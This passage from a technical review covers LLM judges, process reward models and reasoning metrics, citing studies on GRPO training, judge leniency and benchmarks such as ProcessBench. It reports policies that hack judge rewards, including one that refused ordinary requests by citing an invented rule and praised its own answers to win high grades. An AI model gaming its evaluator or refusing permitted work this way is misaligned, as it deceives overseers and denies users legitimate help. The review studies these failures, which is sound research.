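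The judges also became less likely to reject right answers, so their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. To find out whether they had become worse at telling right from wrong or simply more willing to accept, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(R_{\text{wrong}}) - z(R_{\text{right}}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_{\text{wrong}}) + z(R_{\text{right}})\right].$$

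Here $R_{\text{wrong}}$ and $R_{\text{right}}$ are the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge rejects, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the judge separates right from wrong answers better, and a lower $c$ means it accepts answers more readily. Explanations made the judges accept answers more readily, lowering $c$ by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, but had no clear effect on $d'$.

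The content of the explanation mattered. Generic text that didn't support the answer made judges slightly stricter, and a trace copied from a different question made all 14 much stricter. The success of "Solution" in Zhao and colleagues' tests isn't directly comparable, because the response there contained no answer and the judge had the correct one in its prompt.

Cai and colleagues then tried easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time on their own. Persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected from 84% to 77%. GPT-5.4 mini could answer 98.5% of these questions, but its rejection rate still fell by 7.2 percentage points.

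Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations in the main test, but Luna did not do so on a separate set of questions about objects in images. Telling judges to be conservative increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25% in relative terms, and telling them to answer the question themselves first increased it by 13%. The results differed between models. The conservative instruction improved one judge by 22.7 percentage points and made another slightly worse.

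### Why adding more judges may not help

A developer might hope that several judges would correct each other's mistakes. If three judges each make the wrong decision with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

If three judges make independent errors, each with probability $p = 0.2$, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If all three are instead wrong about the same 15% of traces and the rest of their errors are independent, each judge is still wrong 20% of the time, but the majority is wrong about 15.8% of the time. Adding more judges of the same kind would bring this closer to 15% but never below it, because they would also be wrong about those traces.

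*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that LLM judges often repeat the most confident errors of decision models, which work very differently, assigning probabilities to a fixed set of verdicts without writing any text. On 84 items selected because a decision model called Jev was most confident and wrong, three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. The expected rate accounts for each judge's general tendency to give that verdict on similar items. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors 94.8% of the time. The three original judges also repeated 86.5% of a second decision model's most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

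Combining the verdicts didn't solve the problem. A panel that took the median verdict was never significantly more accurate than its best member. Passing only the decision model's uncertain cases to an LLM judge saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

Some of these shared errors may not be errors, because on the sets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed with each other about 62 of Jev's 72 most confident mistakes. The results also may not apply to reasoning. The items were essays, dialogues and answers, and the judges were harsher than people on most of the graded sets, whereas the problem with plausible reasoning is that judges are too lenient. But Cai and colleagues provide some evidence that judges share leniency too. Explanations made 12 of their 14 judges more lenient, so they would have the same effect on most of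 a panel drawn from those judges. A program that counts the days in the refund trace would be more useful than another judge, because fluent writing has no effect on it.

### Reasoning first and reference answers

Judges are more accurate when they write out their reasoning before deciding. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having small Qwen3 models choose the better of two responses. On the reasoning tasks, the 4-billion-parameter judge was 77.1% accurate without reasoning and 96.1% accurate with it. Giving it a reference answer from a stronger model, still without reasoning, raised its accuracy to 85.7%. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained nothing from the reference answer on these tasks but improved from 51.5% to 70.3% when it reasoned.

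Reasoning also made the largest of these judges more consistent when the researchers padded the worse response with extra words. Its verdicts stayed the same 83.5% of the time with reasoning and 73.9% without. Reasoning less than doubled that judge's computation on average.

These gains don't carry over to every kind of bad response. When Zhao and colleagues let judges reason and take a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-7B's false-positive rate on empty responses rose from 12.6% to 40.4%, while Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 66.8% to 50.9%. Both judges had been given the correct answer. In Cai and colleagues' tests, plausible explanations still affected judges that reasoned first. A method can therefore make a judge much better at choosing between two serious attempts and still leave it vulnerable to an empty or misleading one.

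### Finding the wrong step

Step-level benchmarks test the reasoning more directly. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, recognizing a correct final answer and finding an error in the process are different abilities, and developers should measure both. ProcessBench, which *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes, contains solutions to mathematics problems from four datasets of increasing difficulty. The judge has to identify the first wrong step or conclude that there isn't one. The score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions, $a$, and on correct ones, $b$:

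$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A judge that approves everything has $a = 0$ and so scores zero, however many solutions are correct. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains that the measure balances how well a judge detects errors against how often it flags sound reasoning.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) compares LLM judges and process reward models on four datasets. On the hardest, Llama-3.3-70B recognized 90.5% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 28.2% of the flawed ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, recognized 91.7% of the correct solutions and found the first error in 74.8% of the flawed ones. Across all four datasets, o1-mini scored 87.9, GPT-4o scored 61.9, and the best of the paper's own process reward models scored 75.8. The LLM judges date from 2024, so current frontier models would probably score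 higher.

A judge can have low accuracy on flawed solutions without accepting them, because it gets no credit for noticing a problem but blaming the wrong step. Zhang and colleagues tested a process reward model that couldn't see later steps. It found the right step in 49.2% of cases, blamed the wrong one in 37.6% and missed the error entirely in 13.2%. Showing it the rest of the solution reduced the share of cases where it blamed the wrong step to 15.7%. Some steps look like mistakes until a later step corrects or uses them. Details that seem irrelevant may also turn out to matter, so a judge can't safely dismiss them until it has seen the decision.

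Faults are harder to find outside mathematics, because a step there may be neither right nor wrong. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), people labelled the steps of agents that use software tools, with a neutral label for exploratory actions that contributed nothing. The LLMs it tested were biased towards positive labels and had trouble telling neutral steps from errors.

PRMBench, another benchmark built on mathematical solutions, divides errors into finer categories. Zhang and colleagues' best model scored 74.6 out of 100 overall, ahead of an early Gemini reasoning model at 70.3 and GPT-4o at 66.8. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) retrained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to approve fewer bad steps, which raised its overall score from 65.5 to 67.3. The model scored lowest on detecting redundant steps, at 49.1 before retraining and 52.5 after.

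## What happens when a model is trained on a judge's scores

During training, a judge grades many thousands of the model's outputs, so a weakness in the judge that few ordinary traces expose can end up shaping most of what the model writes.

### From grades to updates

Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several outputs for the same question, the judge grades each one, and the algorithm compares every grade with the rest of the group. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give the standard formula:

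$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for output $i$, $G$ is the number of outputs in the group, and $A_i$ is the output's advantage. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a judge gives four refund traces grades of 8, 8, 8 and 9. The mean is 8.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each 8 has an advantage of about −0.58 and the 9 has about +1.73. If the traces are equally good and the judge happened to give one of them an extra point, the update still pushes strongly towards that trace. Grades of 8.0, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. Every token in an output gets that output's advantage, including any tokens that mention the divorce.

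Two things limit the damage. In Liu and colleagues' version, an update stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by 30%. Random errors also tend to cancel out over many groups, because the extra point goes to a different kind of trace each time. But a judge with a slight, consistent preference for longer traces pushes the policy in the same direction in every group, and when nothing else separates the traces, the slight preference has the same effect under GRPO as a large one. This also applies to useful preferences, so a judge that reliably took off a tenth of a point for mentioning the divorce could teach the policy to leave it out. If the judge gives every trace in a group the same grade, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing about which trace was better. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) works out this case formally.

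### Agreement with a better judge

The usual way to choose a judge for training is to check its grades against those of people or a stronger model. Liu and colleagues tested whether this works, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, whose grades define quality in the experiment. It graded responses to a wide range of instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these examples to reproduce its grades. Some of the small judges gave a grade directly, while others reasoned first, having learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. They then trained three small policies against these judges for up to 1,200 updates and had the gold judge grade the policies' responses to 1,000 new instructions. The judges graded whole responses, and the policies didn't write a separate trace.

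Every policy trained against a judge that didn't reason ended up reward hacking severely. The training judge's grades climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's grades fell. Larger judges delayed this, but neither they nor a penalty for drifting from the original model prevented it.

With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's grades kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then quickly. But one policy, built on Llama-3.1-8B, earned high grades by refusing ordinary requests, citing an invented rule to justify the refusal and adding text that praised its own response. It did this consistently in the 100 examples the researchers inspected. The gold judge's prompt already contained rules against manipulation, and adding rules aimed at this strategy did not help. The same strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark called Arena-Hard.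 On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set did not predict any of this. The agreement figures below use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's grades for the policies |
|---|---|---|
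| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasons, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasons, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasons, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 89.34 | Kept rising |

The two judges with agreement of almost exactly 86 had opposite effects. The test set contained ordinary responses, whereas training moves a policy towards responses that nobody thought to include. The rising grades in the last two rows don't show that the responses improved, because the small judges may have learned the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning. Whatever fooled one would then also fool the other. Pairwise judges produced the same split between those that reasoned and those that didn't, and the policy with the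 high scores had again learned to manipulate the judge.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found a milder mismatch. Their judges also graded whole responses, here to medical and scientific questions, against a list of criteria for each question. The stronger of their two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, was less accurate in all four settings when it rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false. The policies trained on those ratings still scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. One possible explanation is that true-or-false verdicts often give several responses in a GRPO group equal rewards, and the ratings produced fewer of these ties.

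In their other experiments, the more accurate judging methods usually produced better policies too. Asking about all the criteria in one request made the judges less accurate in seven of eight settings, and the resulting policies scored higher in only six of 16 comparisons. Giving the verdict before the explanation produced the best policies in 12 of 16 settings and the most accurate verdicts in five of eight. Many of the differences between policies were small, such as 0.261 against 0.269 on a health benchmark. The model that graded the finished policies was gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues' policies had learned to fool.

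A better judge seems to help. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of verdicts, with GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%. The stronger judge reduced hacking, but throughout training the panel continued to reject some of the criteria that judge newly marked as met. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards. It also uses a stronger model to evaluate the trained policies, and it acknowledges that agreement with that model doesn't establish correctness.

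### Wrong answers that look right

Mathematics problems with known answers don't need a gold judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had the small model Qwen3-4B answer school arithmetic problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. The model was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The training used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of outputs, so it didn't involve GRPO's scaling of small differences.

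The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low with an answer format that left little room for reasoning. The judge was given the final answer and a short trace and scored the answer and the reasoning separately, but training used only the answer score. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the pass rate did not inflate, so the judge's rewards caused the inflation.

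A short calculation shows how far a judge's pass rate can exceed the truth. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ is the share of right answers that it rejects, then

$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1 - a)f - am \leq 1 - a.$$

The gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. At an accuracy of 0.20 the limit is 0.80, and training brought the gap to 0.74. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy was about 0.84 and the gap was 0.09. The same limit applies to any yes-or-no property. If 70% of a policy's refund traces contain unneeded details, a judge meant to reject them could overstate the share of clean traces by up to 70 percentage points.

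Adding more judges gave little protection. After training, a panel of judges from three model families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) that had to accept unanimously still passed 55% of the wrong answers in the most favorable run and 65% on average over three runs. When Zhou used the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge not used in training also became easier to fool. The policy had evidently found errors that look plausible to language models in general. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before training, with clean structure and bad arithmetic. They did not rely on format tricks like the contentless openers that fool some judges.

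A judge's scores can drift away from real quality even without training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each coding problem and chose among those that the same model judged correct. As the number of candidates grew from one to 16, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the real one grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed their tests barely changed, from 27% to 29%. Zhang and colleagues report much better results, with an average gain of 17.2 points when the judge chose among 40 responses. Their judges had criteria written for each question, which probably made the task easier. However, they measured the gain with another language model, whereas Zhou ran the programs.

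Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. A judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to an answer first, with the policy's answer still in view, it accepted 1.2%. A stricter version that hid the policy's answer entirely, used as a training reward, accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. This stopped the inflation, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat. The method also needs a judge that can solve the problem. On the coding task, committing first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge and slightly harmed one with 1.7 billion. For the refund trace, the method would check the outcome, which the divorce does not affect.

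### How fast and how far judges fail

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether this gap in ability sets the pace or whether the quality of the judge alone does. He trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school arithmetic with GRPO, in 12 combinations of policy and judge. The judge read the whole solution but answered only whether its final answer was correct. Some of the results after 150 updates show the range:

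| Source of the reward | Size of policy | Answers the judge accepts, before and after | Answers that are correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B judge | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
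| Correct answers | 1.5B | – | 61% → 65% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy did not rise by more than four percentage points in any of the 12. The policies wrote fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes, not strange strings of text. In one solution, every step is correct until it adds 5 + 8 + 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less by the end. Wang measured this initial ability with the AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The rank correlation between AUC and the final extent of hacking was −0.69. Within each model family the larger judge was fooled less, but size was a poor predictor across families. Among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, training with the small policy fooled the Qwen judge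 on 37% of the wrong answers it could initially reject, the Llama judge on 67% and the OLMo judge on 85%.

It is still unclear why some judges are fooled sooner than others. In the comparison Wang chose in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was fooled 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what the gap explanation predicts. But 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and only one combination used a judge smaller than the policy. That judge could solve the problems about as well as the policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervising a model that is clearly more capable than its judge.

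Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge's scores were the only reward, accuracy on new problems rose from under 67% to a peak of 72.6%, then declined while the reward kept increasing. Training on a judge's scores can therefore help for a while, but without correct answers to check against, a developer can't tell when to stop.

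Their remedy adds a critic, which is the same policy with a different prompt. The critic argues that the solution is wrong, and its reward is the share of the judge's votes that go against the solution. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on correct answers, and stayed near that peak for much longer. Without a word limit, the critic's arguments grew longer and it won almost every case, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but restricted what the critic could explain. The judge again ruled on the final answer, and neither the judge nor the critic saw the policy's private reasoning.

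### Rewards that express doubt

Most of these judges turn a shaky verdict into a reward with no reliable indication of how shaky it is. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a decision model that returns a probability that the final answer is correct. They adjusted it to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be correct. The adjustment is

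$$r = \sigma\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b\big),$$

where $p$ is the model's original probability, the logit converts it to log-odds, and $\sigma$ converts the result back to a probability. They chose the numbers $a$ and $b$ to fit 1,024 labeled answers from other models, and then kept them fixed.

They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so that a small difference in probability stays small. In the example with grades of 8, 8, 8 and 9, the advantages would be −0.25 and +0.75. If the 9 were an 8.1, they would be −0.025 and +0.075.

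After 100 updates on a judge's scores, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on 500 mathematics problems. Training on the correct answers gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%, so the improvement came from what the judge rewarded. The average reward never rose above the model's true accuracy, which it would have done if the model had learned to get high scores for wrong answers.

It is less clear that calibration was the reason. A judge that read its probabilities from the ordinary language model underneath, with the same adjustment, reached 75.5%, which was within the margin of error of the decision model's result. Both judges had about 27 billion parameters and were much stronger than the policy. The decision model's AUC on the policy's own answers was 0.956, while the judges in Wang's study started between 0.68 and 0.89, so its success fits his finding that better judges hold up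 better during training. The training was also short, and in Liu and colleagues' study the policies' manipulation rose sharply only after at least 700 updates.

The reward was weaker on problems that the policy usually failed. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% were correct. The policy reached 74.1% with this reward, compared with 75.3% when it trained on correct answers to the same problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each experiment once, with one small policy, and their company built the decision model.

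For these hard problems they also scored the reasoning. The decision model estimates where the first wrong step is, and an answer that it judges wrong still earns partial credit for progress, the expected share of steps before the error:

$$\text{progress} = q_{\text{none}} + \sum_{k=1}^{n} q_k \, \frac{k-1}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps, $q_k$ is the probability that step $k$ contains the first error, and $q_{\text{none}}$ is the probability that there is no error. The model appears to find real errors. The policy succeeded 13.3% of the time when it restarted failed solutions just before the step the model picked, and 6.9% of the time when it restarted them just after that step. When the step was chosen at random, restarting before it or after it made no difference.

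But progress rewards harmless padding that comes before the first error. Suppose the refund trace miscounts the delay as 25 days in step 3 and wrongly approves the refund. Two of its six steps come before the error, so its progress is 0.33. If the remark about the divorce moves from step 5 to the beginning, three steps come before the error and progress rises to 0.5. The policy didn't learn to exploit this in the experiment's 50 updates, during which longer failed answers tended to get lower rewards. A correct trace has no first error, so the remark isn't penalized wherever it appears.

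### Judges whose criticisms are checked

A judge can also grade the reasoning trace alone. A prompt in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) tells the judge to ignore the final answer and not to reward length for its own sake. It lists irrelevant reasoning as a fault, alongside unsupported assumptions and hallucinations. The judge picks one of five levels, from "very poor" to "excellent", which become rewards of 2 to 10. As with the rubrics for evaluation, a two-point loss doesn't show whether irrelevant reasoning was the cause.

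*DeepSeekMath-V2* goes further by checking the reasons behind the grade. Its verifier reads a mathematical proof, lists the problems it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw. At first, the developers rewarded the verifier for how close its score came to an expert's. This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while complaining about errors that didn't exist. They therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of such criticisms, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score:

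$$R_{\text{verifier}} = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

A correct score with an invented justification now receives little or no reward. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier measured this improvement, so the figure could be inflated like the others in this section.

The developers then used GRPO to train a model to write proofs and assess them. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward. The self-assessment counts for the other 24% and must be both accurate and well justified. If the proof is worthless, the model can get up to 0.24 for rating it accurately but gets 0 for rating it perfect. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot, so the developers kept retraining the verifier on new proofs. To label a proof, they ran the verifier many times and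 kept a criticism only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labeling entirely.

The main evidence that this worked comes from human experts rather than from any of these models. They graded the final proofs and found that the system had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results used a large search, with a pool of 64 candidate proofs for each problem and 64 checks of each new proof, so they don't isolate the effect of the training reward.

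Later work has kept the approach. *QED-Nano* (2026) tests graders to find one that is close to human marks and fast enough for training, then uses GRPO to train a small model to write proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a meta-verifier to train its verifier, and accepts a proof only if all eight of the verifier's attempts approve it. Repeated attempts by one model aren't independent, but if they were, and each had a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, eight attempts would catch it 94% of the time. The system outperformed GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting on proofs that it had not trained on. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Aletheia, which has separate components to write, verify and revise proofs, and has been used on competition problems and, later, research mathematics.

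Proofs are a favorable case because a claimed error can be checked against the text. Under *DeepSeekMath-V2*'s three scoring levels, a proof loses half its marks if the verifier finds that it omits a needed detail, but it loses nothing for including a true statement that the argument never uses.

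## Handcrafted metrics and what they predict

Unlike an LLM judge, a handcrafted metric has a formula that anyone can read to see why a trace got its score. But each formula measures something its designers expected to accompany good reasoning, such as longer reasoning or more frequent checking, and that expectation can be wrong.

### Length and keywords

The refund trace has 32 words. A developer who takes length as a sign of careful work would score it higher for mentioning the divorce. A developer who prefers short traces would score it higher without the mention, but deleting the 30-day limit would raise the score just as much, because both steps are five words long. Developers have done both. Tang and colleagues kept the shortest correct trace for each question, and others reward brevity during training, whereas the score used for the LIMO dataset includes credit for length.

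LIMO is a small collection of reasoning traces for training models, and its developers filtered the candidates with a score built mostly from keyword counts. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, computed it in this form:

$$S = 0.30\,z_{\text{length}} + 0.20\,z_{\text{check, verify}} + 0.25\,z_{\text{perhaps, might}} + 0.25\,z_{\text{therefore, since}}.$$

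Each $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which a trace exceeds the average trace. The length term compares word counts, and each of the other terms compares how often a trace uses either of two keywords, as a share of its words. These keyword terms are named after qualities broader than word frequency. "Check" and "verify" represent self-verification, "perhaps" and "might" represent an exploratory approach, and "therefore" and "since" represent adaptive granularity.

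The refund trace contains none of the six keywords, so deleting the mention of the divorce changes only the length term, which lowers the score. Deleting the mention of the limit lowers it by the same amount.

Replacing "so refuse" in step 6 with "therefore refuse" raises the share of "therefore" and "since" from zero to 1 in 32, or 3.1%. If the standard deviation of that share is one percentage point, the last term rises by 3.1 and the score by about 0.78. Yang and colleagues computed the average score of traces from each of 11 models, and these ranged from −0.48 to 0.47. One word has this much effect only because the trace is so short. A 6,000-word trace would need nearly 190 extra "therefores" for the same rise, but a model rewarded for them could easily add them.

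Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, score the structure of an argument instead of its vocabulary. They trained a small classifier to give each sentence one or more of eight labels, including claim, evidence, qualifier (a hedge) and monitoring (a comment on the model's own progress). The score is

$$\text{TRACE} = 0.7\,V + 0.3\,C,$$

where $V$ measures how closely each sentence's labels match a list of approved combinations, and $C$ depends on whether the moves between sentences are good ones, such as evidence to claim, or bad ones, such as monitoring to qualifier.

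The mention of the divorce would probably get full marks on $V$, because a plain statement of evidence matches the approved list exactly. "Perhaps the limit is 30 days" would get half marks, because it combines a claim with a qualifier, but the LIMO score gives credit for "perhaps". Adding the same word can therefore raise one score for reasoning quality and lower another. A developer could raise the structural score by deleting hedges, whether or not the model had grounds for them.

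Kim and Yang report a correlation of 0.74 between their score and accuracy across seven models and 39 benchmarks. Question difficulty may explain some of this, since models probably hedge more and make more mistakes on hard questions. On problems from a US mathematics competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 32% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 92%, but their structural scores were 0.582 and 0.581. On school arithmetic, using the score as a training reward produced a larger improvement than rewarding accuracy alone.

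### Sentence similarity

A different family of metrics compares the meanings of sentences. An embedding model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar they are. In 2022, before models trained to reason at length, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, built a large set of metrics on this idea. The central quantity is the alignment of a step with the source, meaning the question and any material supplied with it:

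$$\alpha_i = \frac{1 + \max_j \cos(h_i, s_j)}{2}.$$

Here $h_i$ is step $i$ and $s_j$ is sentence $j$ of the source. A step's alignment is 1 if it has the same embedding as some source sentence. The trace's "faithfulness" score is the average alignment over all steps, although it only measures resemblance to the source.

Suppose the four refund steps that restate the order record, the policy or the customer's message each have an alignment of 0.95, and the two that draw conclusions each have 0.70. The average is 0.87. Deleting the step about the divorce lowers it to 0.85, because that step repeats the customer's message almost word for word. Deleting "That is 45 days" raises it to 0.90. A trace can most easily score high by copying sentences from the question and inferring as little as possible. A related score also measures how much of the source the trace covers, so leaving out the divorce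 would lower that score too.

The repetition score looks for the two most similar steps in the trace:

$$\text{repetition score} = \frac{1 - \max_{j<i} \cos(h_i, h_j)}{2}.$$

An exact duplicate gives a score of zero. The divorce is unlike anything else in the refund trace, so mentioning it doesn't lower the score. The most similar pair is probably "That is 45 days" and "The limit is 30 days", and deleting either would improve the score but remove a fact the decision depends on.

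### Testing similarity with planted errors

To test these metrics, Golovneva and colleagues took correct step-by-step solutions from six datasets and planted errors of 12 kinds in half of the solutions. They repeated, removed, reordered or negated steps, introduced grammatical mistakes, swapped names, changed numbers and operations, and inserted steps from unrelated problems. None of the 12 kinds of error added a true, relevant-looking step that the answer didn't need.

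Somers' $D$ measures how well a score separates intact traces from damaged ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, every intact trace scores higher than every damaged one. At 0, the score doesn't help tell them apart, and below 0 the damaged traces tend to score higher. The repetition score detected repeated steps well, with $D$ from 0.62 to 1.00 on the five datasets that had more than one step per solution.

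Removed steps were much harder to detect without a reference solution. The similarity between the whole trace and the source had $D$ values from 0.03 to 0.44. On a set of commonsense explanations, the repetition score had a $D$ of −1 for removed steps, so the incomplete traces all scored higher than the intact ones. Traces with fewer steps had fewer chances for two steps to resemble each other.

Most of the other planted errors could be detected with at least one reference-free score, but this depended partly on the embedding model. With an off-the-shelf model, the similarity between the whole trace and the source barely responded to negated steps in the commonsense explanations, with a $D$ of 0.06. After Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned another embedding model on traces containing the same kinds of planted error, $D$ was 0.97. That is impressive for known types of error, but it gives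 less assurance about types that were not in the training data.

Expert annotators also labeled 965 traces written by language models. One label, redundancy, applied to steps that were factual and consistent with the source but not required for the answer, like the mention of the divorce. The repetition score tracked this label, with values of 0.82 on a reading-comprehension dataset and 0.51 on school arithmetic. The alignment scores correlated with it in the wrong direction on the reading questions. Faithfulness had a $D$ of −0.57, so traces with redundant steps usually scored higher, perhaps because those steps restated the passage.

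The repetition score's success is surprising, because a step can be unneeded without repeating anything. Trace length may explain part of it, since traces with redundant steps probably have more steps overall, which makes a close match between some pair of steps more likely. Each dataset also had only 13 to 25 redundant traces, so the exact values are uncertain.

A separate redundancy score compares each step with a correct reference solution and reports the worst match:

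$$\text{redundancy score} = \min_i \frac{1 + \max_j \cos(h_i, r_j)}{2},$$

where $r_j$ is step $j$ of the reference. If the reference left out the divorce, this score could detect it in the refund trace. But it would also penalize a trace that worked out the last day for a refund, 31 March, and compared that with 15 April. That route is sound and just doesn't look like the reference.

A metric that works well on one dataset may need a different threshold on another. Golovneva and colleagues found that a threshold suitable for detecting repetition in science explanations would have flagged almost every commonsense explanation, including the intact ones.

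### Average surprisal

Surprisal measures how unexpected a token is to a particular language model:

$$s_k = -\log p(t_k \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{k-1}),$$

where $t_k$ is the token and $p$ is the probability that the model gave it after reading everything before it. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has 4.6. The average over a trace is low when the text is predictable. Developers have used low averages as a sign of fluency, and to find traces that a model in training should be able to follow.

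In the refund case, the customer's message is in the model's input, so a step that repeats it is easy to predict and may well lower the average surprisal. A step that repeats an earlier step is even easier to predict. In the *ROSCOE* experiments with planted errors, repeating a step improved a score based on average surprisal on all five datasets where a step could be repeated, with a $D$ of −0.69 on the commonsense explanations. A developer who selected traces for low surprisal would therefore tend to favor repetitive ones.

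### Eleven teachers and five students

A metric could fail to measure good reasoning and still be useful for choosing training data. Yang and colleagues tested this with distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's traces. Eleven teachers (4 billion to 671 billion parameters) each solved the same 5,000 mathematics problems. The researchers trained five students (3 billion to 14 billion parameters) on each teacher's traces separately and tested them on four sets of mathematics problems.

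Models that solved more problems were not reliably better teachers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.1% on the tests, but the smallest student scored 29.6% after training on its traces. The same student reached 34.2% with traces from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller teacher that scored 82.5%. Average surprisal didn't explain the difference. The student learned little from traces that were very predictable to it, and very surprising ones also worked badly.

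Yang and colleagues proposed a metric to find traces between these extremes. It uses each token's rank in the student's predictions, which is 1 for the most probable token, 2 for the next and so on. The rank-surprisal ratio is

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k,\, 100)}{\sum_k s_k},$$

and a lower value is better. The best tokens are ones that the student gives a low probability but still ranks near the top. A token with a probability of 0.1 that is the student's second choice adds 2 to the top of the fraction and 2.3 to the bottom. A first choice with a probability of 0.95 adds 1 to the top but only 0.05 to the bottom, so it contributes almost nothing new. A very unlikely token, with a probability of 0.0001 and a rank in the hundreds, adds 100 to the top and 9.2 to the bottom. The limit of 100 stops a few bizarre tokens from determining the result.

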